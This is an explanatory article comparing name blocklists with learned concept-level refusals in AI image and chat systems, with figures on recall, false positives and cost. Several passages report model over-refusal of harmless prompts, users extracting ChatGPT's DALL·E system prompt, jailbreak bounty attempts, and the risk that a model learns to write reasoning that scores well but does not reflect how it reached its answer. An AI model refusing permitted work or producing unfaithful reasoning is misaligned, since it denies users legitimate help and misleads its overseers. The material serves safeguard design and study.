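# Named-entity blocklists and concept-level refusals in generative AI

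## Two ways to make a model refuse

Companies that run generative AI models forbid some of what people ask for, and they need software to detect and stop forbidden requests or outputs. Engineers can build this software in two basic ways. They can store a blocklist of names or terms and refuse whatever matches an entry. Many blocklists contain named entities, which are particular people, characters, brands, works or places with proper names. For concept-level refusals, engineers instead train a model to recognise a kind of harm however the user words the request.

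Commercial systems have used both methods for years. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes the safeguards that protected its image generator at the time, including textual blocklists and safety classifiers, which are separate models that score a prompt or an output for policy violations. Microsoft sells both methods in one product, and its *What is Azure AI Content Safety?* lists adjustable sensitivity levels and blocklist management among the features.

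### One policy, written twice

Suppose an image service forbids deceptive or sexual images of real people, much as OpenAI does. The *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* classifies political and sexual deepfakes of real people as violations of OpenAI's usage policies.

One way to enforce the policy is to write down the names of the people whom users are most likely to target. Call the list L and the request x. Before matching, the software normalises the request: it might put everything in lower case and strip out accents and stray spaces, so that trivial differences in typing do not matter. The rule is then:

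Refuse x if some entry of L occurs in normalised x.

The other way is to collect many requests that people have labelled as violating or permitted, and to train a classifier on them. For any new request the classifier returns p(x), an estimate of the probability that x violates the policy. The engineers choose a threshold t, and the rule is:

Refuse x if p(x) > t.

The classifiers described here all compare a score with a cut-off, but the score is not always a probability. *Not Safe for All* (2026), an audit of how safety filters for image generators treat dialect, covers two text filters that use different kinds of score. NSFW-T flags a prompt at a score of 0.5. Latent Guard turns the prompt into an embedding (a list of numbers, arranged so that similar meanings lie close together) and flags it when its similarity to the embedding of a harmful concept exceeds 9.0131. Microsoft's service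 grades severity from 0 to 7 and triggers when the grade reaches a set threshold, according to the documentation page *Azure Content Safety*.

The list contains members of a class, while the learned rule is meant to capture what makes something a member. The list's entries are people, but this policy forbids a kind of picture, and nothing in the list represents deception or sex. The list is a proxy for the policy, and it works well only where most requests that name these people are harmful and few harmful requests omit their names.

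OpenAI has moved between the two approaches. For its DALL·E models, it tried to prevent any image of a public figure. Under its *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), it stopped blocking all images of adult public figures and instead blocked specific kinds of content, such as violence, hateful imagery or erotic content. It also let public figures opt out of being depicted. A list suits opt-outs because each one applies to a particular person, not to a general concept that a model could learn.

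The learned rule's own weakness is that nobody can directly see what it has learned. *OVERT* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of harmless prompts that look harmful, argues that some image models rely heavily on sensitive keywords regardless of context. It pairs harmless prompts with harmful versions. In the category of illegal activities, two image generators refused the harmless prompts more often than the harmful ones, the opposite of what a rule based on the concept should do. FLUX1.1-Pro refused 72.5% of the harmless prompts and 58.4% of the harmful ones, while DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT refused 74% and 67%, on a smaller sample.

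### What the rule is keyed to, and where it acts

Discussions of safeguards often conflate what a rule targets with where it acts. A rule can target a string of characters, an entity (a particular person, under whatever name or description) or a concept. A prompt filter checks the request before the system generates anything, and an output check examines the result before the user sees it. Other methods work inside the model, by changing its weights or by steering it while it generates. Nearly every combination of target and location is possible.

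| Keyed to | Prompt filter | Inside the model | Output check |
|---|---|---|---|
| String | Match the request against a list of names | No direct equivalent, since weights store no list | Match generated text against a list of names |
| Entity | Work out whom the request means, then refuse or substitute a generic description | Edit the weights so that the model no longer draws one chosen person (concept erasure) | Detect a public figure in the finished image |
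| Concept | Score the request for sexual or deceptive content | Train the model to refuse, or steer generation away from sexual content | Score the finished image for sexual or deceptive content |

DALL·E 3 used methods from several of these cells. Besides the blocklists and classifiers, OpenAI had ChatGPT remove the names of public figures from requests, and ran a classifier on finished images to catch public figures who appeared anyway. String matching on output is rarer for images but simple for text, and ChatGPT's blocked personal names are the well-known case. SLD, one of the guardrails in *Not Safe for All*, is an example from the middle column. It needs no retraining, because it works while the model is turning noise into a picture, pushing each step away from harmful concepts.

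People can easily attribute a filter's result to what it looks for when the cause is whether it checks the prompt or the image. In *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested several filters with the image model Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 6,432 risky prompts. They made two images per prompt and counted the prompt as a failure if either image was risky. The failure rate, averaged over 14 categories, was 79% with no filter, 11.9% with a keyword list and 17% with NSFW-T, the learned text filter. Two learned filters that checked the images left it at 51% and 66.2%.

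These results don't show that lists beat learned judgement. The researchers built the keyword list for this benchmark because an existing list was too narrow, so its score overstates how well it would do elsewhere. NSFW-T is a learned filter, like the two image classifiers, but it scored close to the keyword list, which also reads the prompt. Prompt filters don't always do better than image filters, though. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports that when the company tested a newer system with adversarial prompts, the image layer caught 87.3% of the violating images and the prompt layer 77.2%. A claim that "filters" catch some percentage of harmful requests therefore means little unless the reader knows what the filters match on and whether they check the prompt or the image.

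Outsiders often cannot tell which mechanism caused a refusal. Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, tested fourteen image models on characters, celebrities and logos. Some providers return an error code for a moderation refusal, but the code does not identify the mechanism, so the researchers could only compare refusal rates. Two Amazon models and one from Runway refused about 80% of the prompts that named their subject. Across all fourteen models, the average refusal rate for prompts that only described the subject was 7–8%. A list of names would produce this pattern, but a learned classifier could too, because a name is strong evidence of what the user wants.

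### Counting the mistakes

A safeguard can fail by letting a violation through or by blocking something the policy allows. The table shows ten invented requests to the service with the policy above. The service's blocklist includes a senator and an actor but not a schoolteacher, who is also a real person. The last column gives the score from a made-up classifier.

| Request | Under the policy | List | p(x) |
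|---|---|---|---|
| Faked news photo of the senator, by name | Violates | Refuse | 0.93 |
| Sexual image of the actor, by name | Violates | Refuse | 0.97 |
| Faked news photo of the senator, by description only | Violates | Allow | 0.56 |
| Faked photo of the schoolteacher, by name | Violates | Allow | 0.31 |
| Portrait of the senator for a school poster, by name | Permitted | Refuse | 0.22 |
| Obviously satirical cartoon of the actor, by name | Permitted | Refuse | 0.38 |
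| Film poster with an invented detective in handcuffs | Permitted | Allow | 0.62 |
| Anatomical drawing for a textbook | Permitted | Allow | 0.12 |
| Mountain lake at dawn | Permitted | Allow | 0.01 |
| Bowl of fruit | Permitted | Allow | 0.01 |

Recall is the share of violating requests that the safeguard catches. The list catches two of four, so its recall is 50%. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted requests that the safeguard blocks. The list blocks two of six, so its false-positive rate is 33%. Blocking permitted requests is called over-blocking, or over-refusal in papers on language models.

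With the threshold at 0.5, the classifier blocks three of the four violations (75% recall) and one permitted request, the film poster (a 17% false-positive rate). At 0.3, it blocks all four violations, but it also blocks both the poster and the satirical cartoon, which doubles the false-positive rate to 33%. At 0.7, it blocks no permitted requests, but recall falls to 50%. The blocklist has no threshold, so its owners can only add or remove entries, and adding the schoolteacher would block the faked photo along with every harmless picture of her.

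A better classifier can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other, which moving the threshold cannot do. OpenAI's starting version of a sexual-imagery detector for DALL·E 3 had 88.9% recall and a false-positive rate of 22.3% on one of its test sets. Tuning and work on the training data cut the false-positive rate to 10.4%, while recall barely changed, at 88.1%.

Both measures depend on which requests go into the test. OpenAI's 2025 addendum scores GPT-4o's image generator on avoiding over-refusal, with 1 as a perfect score. With all safeguards in place, it scored 0.856 on conversations with red-teamers, who were trying to break it, and 0.993 on prompts meant to reflect ordinary use. Benchmarks like Cheng and colleagues', which select harmless prompts that tend to provoke refusals, will also give much higher refusal rates than everyday traffic.

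Even a low false-positive rate produces many wrong refusals at scale. If 1,000 out of a million requests violate the policy, a safeguard with 90% recall and a 1% false-positive rate catches 900 violations and blocks 9,990 permitted requests, so about eleven of every twelve refusals are mistakes. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) put the company's output at 4 billion images a week. If permitted requests reached that volume, a 0.1% false-positive rate would mean 4 million wrong refusals a week.

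A checker's measured accuracy also depends on who decides what counts as a violation. For *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), two people labelled 400 generated images as safe or unsafe and resolved disagreements by discussion. Three learned checkers agreed with the final labels 59%, 73.5% and 89.2% of the time. The gap can be wider when the people judging are not the ones the developers had in mind. *Going PLACES* (2026) gathered images that participants in the Global South had judged harmful, and the classifier ShieldGemma 2 passed 55.5% of them as safe. It may have missed some of them because the test covered only violence, sexually explicit material and dangerous content.

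### Four test cases

Four kinds of request are enough to show how the two rules differ. The table shows what each rule should do with them if it works exactly as designed. The list here is the simplest kind, containing only names and applied only to the prompt.

| Test case | Example | Policy requires | List | Learned rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Listed name, harmful request | Faked arrest photo of the senator, by name | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
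| Listed name, harmless request | The senator on a school poster | Allow | Refuse | Allow |
| Harmful request without the name | The same faked photo, with the senator only described | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |
| Harmful request about someone unlisted | Faked photo of the schoolteacher, by name | Refuse | Allow | Refuse |

In theory, the learned rule gets all four cases right and the list gets one. The gap is this wide partly because three of the cases were chosen to show where the rules disagree, and how much each case matters depends on how often it occurs. The score also depends on the policy. If the senator had opted out of all depiction, the school poster would be a violation and the list would be right to refuse it.

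Working as designed is harder for a learned rule than for a list. Software can match strings reliably, but recognising the senator from a description requires knowledge of the senator. Sometimes the prompt doesn't refer to a particular person at all. OpenAI found that an early version of DALL·E 3 sometimes drew a real celebrity when the user had asked only for "a famous pop-star". In such cases, any prompt filter has little information to act on, because the likeness becomes visible only in the output.

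The schoolteacher is hard for a different reason. The wording of a request may not show whether a name belongs to a living person, because a request about a private individual can be identical to one about a character in a novel. A learned rule can refuse to make the faked photo without determining whether the person is real, but it will then also refuse some requests from novelists.

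## How a blocklist of names works

A blocklist filter refuses a request if it contains an entry from the list, but engineers still have to decide what counts as a match. Suppose the image service's list includes an invented senator called Zoë Marsh. Users will type her name in capitals, without the dots over the e, with a middle name or with a letter wrong. These are all different strings of characters, so the filter has to treat some different strings as equal to recognise them. Each time engineers loosen the comparison, the filter also starts to match requests unrelated to the senator.

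### From request to match

The table starts with the strictest comparison. Each later row shows one way of loosening it, with a form of the name that the filter now catches and an innocent request that it now blocks.

| What the filter does | Form of the name it catches | Innocent request it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Compares exact characters | Zoë Marsh | A birthday card for another Zoë Marsh |
| Ignores case and accents | ZOE MARSH | A birthday card for a Zoe Marsh who writes her name without the dots |
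| Ignores punctuation | Zoe-Marsh | "My daughter Zoe. Marsh in the background." |
| Ignores spaces as well | ZoeMarsh | "Zoe marshals a parade" |
| Allows one extra word in the middle | Zoe Anne Marsh | "Zoe paints marsh birds" |
| Allows one wrong letter | Zoe Marsch | A portrait of Joe Marsh |
| Adds her nickname, "the Heron" | The Heron | "The heron at dawn" |

The filter normalises the request and the list in the same way. Even when the user types an accent correctly, the name may not match, because software can store ë as a single character or as an e followed by a separate mark. The two look identical on screen but do not match until the filter converts both to one form. Stripping accents altogether does little harm to this name, but it turns the Spanish surname Peña into "pena", the Spanish word for sorrow. Ignoring capitals matters most for one-word entries. If an entry were just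 "Marsh", the filter would also block requests for a painting of a marsh.

Next, the filter splits the request into words. Without this step, a search for "zoe marsh" would also find "Zoe Marshall". The chatbot filter described in *Denied words*, a page of vendor documentation, ignores case and punctuation but never matches part of a word. Splitting is harder in Chinese, Japanese and Thai, which do not put spaces between words, so the software has to work out where each word ends.

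The Aho–Corasick algorithm (1975) makes exact matching fast. It combines all the blocklist's entries into one structure and reads the request once, so searching for 10,000 names takes little longer than searching for ten.

Pattern matching checks text against a template instead of a fixed string. The template is usually a regular expression, a compact notation for sets of strings. One template could match "zoe", then at most one other word, then "marsh". The person who writes the template decides exactly which variants count, but has to think of them in advance.

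Approximate matching handles variants that nobody wrote down. A common measure is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one string into another. The rule becomes:

Refuse x if some part of normalised x is within k edits of an entry in L.

This gives the list something like a classifier's threshold. At k = 0 the filter catches only exact matches. At k = 1, with an alphabet of 26 letters and a space, it also catches the 504 strings one edit away from the nine characters of "zoe marsh": 234 by substitution, 261 by insertion and 9 by deletion. At k = 2 there are more than 100,000. Nearly all of these strings are gibberish that no one will type, so the harm depends on how many are real names or phrases, such as "Joe Marsh" and "Zoe March", which are each one edit away.

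Some systems compare sounds instead of letters. Soundex, an old method for indexing surnames, keeps the first letter and turns the consonants after it into digits. Many misspellings of Marsh get the same code as the correct spelling, M620, but so do the names March, Marx, Mark and Morris.

None of these methods connects Zoë Marsh with "the Heron". Someone has to know the nickname and add it, along with any former name, stage name or title. Some aliases are also safer to list than others. "Senator Marsh" is fairly specific, though it also matches every other senator with that surname, while a nickname that is also an ordinary word will mostly match text that uses the word in its ordinary sense.

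### What looser matching costs

Suppose that in one week the service receives 500 harmful requests that name the senator, 450 that spell her name correctly and 50 that misspell it. It also receives 2,000 permitted requests about people called Joe Marsh or Zoe March. Exact matching catches 450 of the harmful requests, or 90%, and blocks none of the permitted ones. If allowing one edit catches 40 of the misspellings, recall rises to 98%, but the filter also blocks all 2,000 permitted requests, which is 50 wrong refusals for each additional harmful request it catches.

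A senator called Wilhelmina Oxenthwaite would produce far fewer false matches, because hardly anyone has a name within one or two edits of hers. It therefore makes sense to set the tolerance separately for each entry, with strict matching for short, common names and looser matching for long, rare ones.

Small error rates also add up across a long list. If each of 10,000 entries wrongly matched one request in ten million, and the errors rarely overlapped, the whole list would wrongly match about one request in a thousand.

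Better matching can only help with people who are on the list. Let c be the share of violating requests that refer to a listed person by some form of their name, and m the share of those that the filter recognises. Leaving accidents aside:

Recall = c × m.

If c is 60% and m is 90%, recall is 54%. Perfect matching would raise recall only to 60%, because the other 40% of violations name someone who isn't on the list or name nobody.

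Recall is zero for the schoolteacher who is not on the list, because the filter has no entry for her name. It would block a request about her only by accident, either because her name, say Zoe March, happens to match an entry or because the user asks for a faked photo of her with the senator, who is on the list.

### What happens after a match

The simplest response to a match is to refuse. With the blocklists that Microsoft offers for models on its Azure cloud, a prompt that matches an entry returns an error. If the model's answer contains a match, the answer stops there, much as ChatGPT's answers did when they reached one of its blocked personal names. Cutting off an answer is awkward when the service displays words as the model produces them. "Zoe" may already be on the screen when the model produces "Marsh", so a filter has to hold back the last few words until it has checked them if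 it is to hide the whole name.

Other products offer milder responses. The filter described in Cloudera's *Content filters in Guardrails* can reject the request or replace the matched text with asterisks. The filter described in *Denied words* can flag a match and let the content through, so an owner can see what a new entry would match before enforcing it.

A system can also rewrite the prompt. In OpenAI's 2023 system for DALL·E 3, ChatGPT rewrote users' requests before passing them to the image generator. In one of OpenAI's examples, the user asked for LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby. ChatGPT changed the name to "a professional basketball player" and kept the race and the painting style. It also described branded objects in generic terms. OpenAI built its blocklists from its work on DALL·E 2, its own search for risks and the results from early users. After a trial of an early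 version, it extended the list of specific public figures, and it planned to keep a separate list of living artists and update it as needed.

Users soon got ChatGPT to output what appeared to be its instructions for this job. OpenAI did not confirm them, but The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for AI image generation* reports that different accounts got the same text. The instructions required ChatGPT to replace a person's name even if it was misspelled or ChatGPT could not identify the person. ChatGPT also had to avoid titles that would reveal who the person was, for example by writing "politician" instead of "president". If the name would appear only as written text in the picture, ChatGPT had to leave it unchanged.

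Simple string matching cannot follow instructions like these. It cannot distinguish a request for a picture of Zoë Marsh from a request for a poster with her name on it, and it cannot remove an unlisted name. A language model can attempt both. Under these instructions, it would also have removed the schoolteacher's name from a request, although she was on no list.

Rewriting also fails users with permitted requests, because they receive a picture of somebody else. ChatGPT had instructions to make these changes silently, so users might not know why the picture was wrong. OpenAI acknowledged that automatic rewriting can alter the meaning of a prompt.

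A written rule can cover more artists than a list does. OpenAI said its blocklist contained living artists, but the extracted instructions covered any artist whose last work was less than 100 years old, including Picasso, who died in 1973. ChatGPT was to replace the artist's name with three adjectives, a movement or period, and the artist's main medium. This rule didn't require a list of every artist of the past century, but ChatGPT had to know roughly when each one had worked. For brands and copyrighted characters, OpenAI said it could not anticipate every permutation.

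### Lists in commercial products

GitHub's Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, had one of the cruder lists. According to NYU's *Banned*, the computer scientist Brendan Dolan-Gavitt found that Copilot checked both the user's input and its own output against a built-in list of 1,170 words. Besides offensive terms, the list included "Israel", "Palestine", "communist", "liberal" and "socialist". Dolan-Gavitt called it "really just a list of bad words" and thought that some entries were there more to prevent embarrassment than to protect users.

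Copilot stored the words as hashes. A hash function turns any string into a scrambled code of fixed length, and the same string always gives the same code. The filter can hash each word in the user's text and look for that code on the list. The list contains no readable words, which keeps the slurs on it out of plain sight. Hashing also limits the matching, because changing one letter normally produces a completely different code, so the filter cannot detect that two words are nearly the same. To catch a misspelling, the owners would have to add its hash separately or correct the spelling before hashing.

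Amazon and Microsoft both sell word lists to companies that build their own AI applications. They also sell rules that the customer defines in ordinary language, and a learned model judges whether a text fits the definition. Microsoft regards its standard classifiers as sufficient for most moderation and offers blocklists for terms specific to a customer's use. Its two blocklist services have different limits. Azure AI Content Safety checks any text the customer sends against the customer's lists, while the other service attaches lists to a particular model on Azure and accepts regular expressions as well as exact terms.

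Amazon's cloud division, AWS, includes both kinds of rule in Guardrails, a set of filters for models on its Bedrock service. AWS's *Remove a specific list of words and phrases from conversations* describes the word filters, which look for exact matches in prompts and responses. AWS's *Block denied topics to help remove harmful content* covers the plain-language rules. A bank, for instance, could define "investment advice" in a sentence or two, and the filter would look for that subject however a customer phrased the question. How long the definition can be depends on which version of the filter the bank chooses (AWS, *Safeguard tiers for guardrails policies*). AWS's *Amazon Bedrock endpoints and quotas* and Microsoft's description of its custom categories list some of the other limits.

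| Product | What the customer supplies | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Azure AI Content Safety blocklists | Terms | 10,000 terms across all lists; 128 characters each |
| Blocklists for models on Azure | Terms or regular expressions | 10,000 terms per list; 1,000 characters each |
| Bedrock word filters | Words, or phrases of up to three words | 10,000 items; 100 characters per word |
| Azure custom categories (standard) | A definition and examples | 3 categories; 1,000-character definition; 50 to 5,000 positive examples; English only |
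| Bedrock denied topics | A definition and, optionally, examples | 30 topics; 200 or 1,000 characters per definition; 5 sample phrases per topic |

A list of 10,000 entries can hold the names of a national parliament's members, but not those of every public figure in the world, and each alias takes another entry. Bedrock's three-word limit allows "Zoe Anne Marsh" but excludes many longer names and almost any description of a person. The limit of 30 topics is much lower than the limit of 10,000 words, but one topic can cover an unlimited number of phrasings.

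AWS tells customers, "Don't use denied topics to capture entities or words", and one of its examples of a bad topic is any statement that contains a particular person's name. For names, it recommends its word filters, which use a list, or its filters for personal information, even though it also sells denied topics, a learned alternative that costs more to use.

### The case for lists

For policies about particular names, such as opt-outs, exact matching is reliable for the spellings on the list. The filter's owner can also work out beforehand what it will do with any given string.

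When a blocklist blocks something by mistake, the cause is easy to find. Azure AI Content Safety returns the name of the list and the entry that matched. If the filter has blocked a birthday card, the owner can see that it matched "Zoe Marsh" and decide whether to keep the entry. A classifier score such as 0.62 gives the owner much less information about the cause.

Users benefit from this openness only if the owner publishes the list or explains the refusal. Copilot's users had neither a list nor an explanation. In *Copilot stops working on gender*, an archived GitHub discussion, people complained that the assistant stopped working on code containing words such as "gender". One reported it as a bug because the behaviour was unexpected and undocumented.

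Lists are also cheap to run. In AWS's European Sovereign Cloud, word filters are free and denied topics cost about €0.26 per 1,000 text units of up to 1,000 characters each (*Amazon Bedrock pricing*). Checking a million short prompts against denied topics would therefore cost about €259. That is a small sum for many businesses, and the price of learned filters can fall quickly. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails reduces pricing by up to 85%* (2024) announced a cut in the dollar price of denied topics to $0.15 per 1,000 text units. Lists also have an advantage in speed. In its main US regions, AWS's default quotas allow 500 text units a second through word filters and 50 or 200 through denied topics, depending on the version. These are commercial limits, so they are only a rough guide to how much computing each filter needs.

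A match on the list can also let a service skip other checks. Azure customers can set the service to stop as soon as an entry matches, without running the classifiers. Bedrock instead checks a prompt against all the customer's rules in parallel. If any rule blocks the prompt, the customer pays for the check but not for the model's answer, according to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*.

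According to the same document, AWS periodically updates the models behind its filters, applies the updates automatically, and advises customers to keep testing. A topic rule could therefore treat the same prompt differently later, even if the customer has changed nothing. A customer's own word list is more predictable because it changes only when the customer edits it. Ready-made lists don't offer the same assurance, since AWS continually updates the profanity list it supplies with Bedrock.

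Owners can also change a list quickly. An edit to either of Microsoft's blocklists usually takes effect in about five minutes. According to Microsoft's *Quickstart*, training one of its standard custom categories takes around five to ten hours, and the customer must first collect at least 50 examples. Microsoft has a faster option for emerging incidents, which uses embeddings to find text with a similar meaning and can match images. For an opt-out, though, the owner only needs to add the person's name and its known variants, and within minutes the list starts blocking requests that use them.

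## How a refusal is trained to follow a concept

A blocklist's owner can add a person's name in minutes, but an entry such as "deceptive images of real people" would match only requests that contained those exact words. To block a kind of content, engineers can train the generative model itself to refuse, or train a safety classifier to check prompts and outputs. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does both.

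### From a written policy to a refusal

Suppose the image service puts a chat model in front of its image generator, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT and DALL·E 3. The company wants the chat model to refuse requests for faked news photos of real people. Its engineers could train the model in four steps:

1. They write a policy that defines what counts as deceptive and what stays allowed, such as obvious satire.
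2. They collect requests on both sides of the line, such as a faked arrest photo of the senator and a cartoon of her.
3. They pair requests with good answers and fine-tune the model on the pairs, which means adjusting its weights so that it becomes more likely to produce answers like these.
4. They have the model answer many more requests, and a grader scores the answers. The grader is often another model with the policy in its prompt. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely, a process called reinforcement learning.

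Older methods don't train the model on the text of the policy. People judge the model's answers in reinforcement learning from human feedback, while a model judges them using written principles in Constitutional AI. In both methods, according to OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), the policy only helps to produce labels, and the model has to work out the rule from examples. OpenAI's *Improving Model Safety Behavior with Rule-Based Rewards* describes a way to do this with little new human data, by scoring answers against separate clauses of the policy.

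Deliberative alignment trains the model on the policy itself. OpenAI starts with a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers and has had no safety training. For each training request, the engineers put the relevant part of the policy in the prompt. The model writes reasoning that refers to the policy, followed by an answer, and a grader with access to the policy filters out poor examples. The engineers then delete the policy from the prompt and fine-tune the model on the request, reasoning and answer, so that it learns to recall and apply the policy without being shown it. Reinforcement learning follows with the same grader, so neither stage needs people to write or label the answers.

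For the faked photo of the schoolteacher, the reasoning might be that the policy forbids realistic images of real people in events that never happened, the user wants one, and nothing suggests fiction or satire, so the model should refuse.

*Deliberative Alignment, And The Spec*, a commentary on the method, notes that OpenAI considers the model's reasoning when selecting examples for fine-tuning, but not when scoring responses in reinforcement learning. If the grader rewarded the reasoning, the model might learn to write whatever reasoning scored well, even if it had little to do with how the model reached its answer.

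OpenAI compared o1, a model it trained this way, with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. It reports that o1 both gave fewer harmful answers and refused fewer harmless requests. It also reports that o1 did well in situations unlike those in its training data. But o1 differed from the other models in much more than its safety training, so the comparison cannot show how much of the gain came from teaching it the policy.

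### Answering the safe part

Deliberative alignment still trained models to choose between complying and refusing. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) argue that this choice suits dual-use requests badly, because the same information can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. They asked o3, another OpenAI model trained this way, the same technical question in two wordings. o3 answered one in full and refused the other, which sounded slightly more malicious. When a refusal depends on the user's intent, the model often has little evidence of it beyond the wording.

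OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a newer method, safe completion, which bases the judgement on the model's answer instead of the user's intent. During fine-tuning, the model learns to answer harmless requests fully and to give general answers, without operational detail, where the policy restricts a subject but does not forbid it. If it cannot safely help with any part of a request, it refuses, briefly explains why and suggests alternatives.

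In reinforcement learning, each answer gets a safety score s and a helpfulness score h, both between 0 and 1. An answer can be helpful by doing what the user asked or by offering a useful alternative. The reward is:

r = h × s.

The policy lets the model give only a broad overview of what is commonly known about car thieves' methods. The table gives invented scores for four answers to a question about those methods.

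| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| Broad overview, with advice on protecting a car | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.70 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |

A reward for correct refusals would treat this question as either allowed or forbidden. Here the broad overview scores highest, and the bare refusal scores little better than the detailed instructions. OpenAI also had to change its policy on wrongdoing, which now depends on whether the answer would make a harmful act materially easier, rather than on whether the user was seeking advice or instructions. If a user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should still refuse, even if the information would otherwise be allowed.

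An image service has fewer ways to fulfill part of a request, because a deceptive picture rarely has a harmless part that the service could provide on its own. The chat model could still offer to draw the senator as a cartoon that nobody would mistake for a photograph.

To test safe completion, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that were meant to differ only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. That comparison is closer to what users experienced, but the two models also differ in many other ways. Each model gave four answers to each of about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT traffic, and another model graded the answers.

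In the controlled comparison, safe completion made answers to dual-use prompts safer and left safety on harmless and malicious prompts about the same. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, partly because the scale gives a bare refusal the lowest mark by definition. Outside that comparison, GPT-5's answers were safe more often than o3's, by 9 percentage points on dual-use prompts and 10 on malicious ones.

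Human reviewers reached similar conclusions without seeing OpenAI's policy. On 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's more helpful in 30%.

The newer models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 42.7% of o3's unsafe answers as moderate or high harm, compared with 14.7% of GPT-5's.

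In the controlled test, safe completion did slightly worse in one area, malicious prompts about illicit activities, though the extra failures were probably minor. The reward formula may be partly responsible. In the table above, an overview with slightly too much detail gets four times the reward of a bare refusal, so a model that cannot find a good safe answer has some incentive to break the policy a little. *ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more conservative approach, leaving what the model refuses unchanged and trying to make the refusals more explanatory and constructive.

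### Training a classifier from a constitution

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic tried training a model to refuse successful attacks, the refusals did not reliably carry over to new settings, for example from ordinary text to code. The researchers instead built separate classifiers to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The classifiers mainly targeted universal jailbreaks, prompting strategies that get round a model's safeguards on most of the forbidden questions in a field.

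Training the classifier starts from a constitution, a set of rules in ordinary language about what is forbidden and what is permitted. In the version for chemical weapons, forbidden topics include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while permitted topics include school chemistry, cooking and common medicines. Harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as making a fake ID, also count as permitted because this classifier has to recognise only chemical weapons.

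A language model without safety training then writes requests for every category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The engineers remove any accidental refusals. They create more examples by translating and paraphrasing the remaining ones and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add harmless requests and answers collected from contractors. To cover a new kind of harm, Anthropic can edit the constitution and generate new data without waiting for people to collect and label examples.

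The input classifier is a fine-tuned language model that completes a sentence about whether the conversation is harmful. The output classifier works while the answer is still appearing. After each token (a word or part of a word), it estimates

p(y = 1 | t₁, …, tₖ),

where t₁ to tₖ are the tokens so far and y = 1 means that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the answer stops. During training, every partial answer carries the label of the complete one, so the classifier learns to spot harmful answers early. The engineers also gradually switch from the score at each token to the highest score so far. This matches how the classifier works in practice, because once it has stopped an answer, a lower score later cannot restart it. In a test on 10,000 answers to jailbreak attempts, the system cut off 1.17% too late, after harmful information had already appeared.

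Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of an early prototype. About 183 people actively tried, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. None of them reported a jailbreak that got answers to all ten forbidden questions in even half the detail an unguarded model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which is too much for a real product.

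For the next version, the researchers used a smaller model, greatly expanded the permitted side of the constitution and reset the thresholds. They tested it only on chemical weapons. The classifiers reduced the success rate of automated jailbreak attempts from 86% to less than 5%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

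The 0.38-point figure applies to a single narrow policy. With the prototype's broader constitution, the improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on real traffic. The rate also varies widely between users. The chemical-weapons classifiers wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam benchmark, but 26% of those in GPQA, a set of very difficult science questions. Larger classifiers made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of protection, so the mistakes seem to be partly due to the classifiers' limited ability in chemistry.

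### A cheaper second generation

The original classifiers scored the prompt and the answer separately, so they could miss exchanges that look harmless unless the two are read together. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced them with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer in the context of the prompt. The new classifier caught more attacks but used 50% more compute than the original pair.

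To reduce computation, the researchers put a smaller classifier in front of the larger one. It checks all traffic and passes on about 10%. Many false alarms are acceptable at this stage because a flag leads to a closer check rather than a refusal.

The final system makes the first check cheaper still. A language model produces long lists of numbers, called activations, as it processes text, and a probe reuses them instead of running another model. With a for the activations, the probe computes

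p = σ(w · a + b),

where training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. For one openly available model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. To keep one odd word from triggering a flag, they average the probe's raw scores over 16 tokens during training and use a similar running average afterwards.

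The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier. The system then combines their raw scores, weighting the probe at 0.55 and the classifier at 0.45. This works better than using either alone because the two tend to make different mistakes.

The table compares the designs. A serious failure here is an attack that got answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

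| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | Serious failures per 1,000 red-team queries | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then large one | 27.8 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The clearest gain is lower compute use. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports about 1% added compute for traffic to Claude Opus 4.0, down from 23.7% in the 2025 system.

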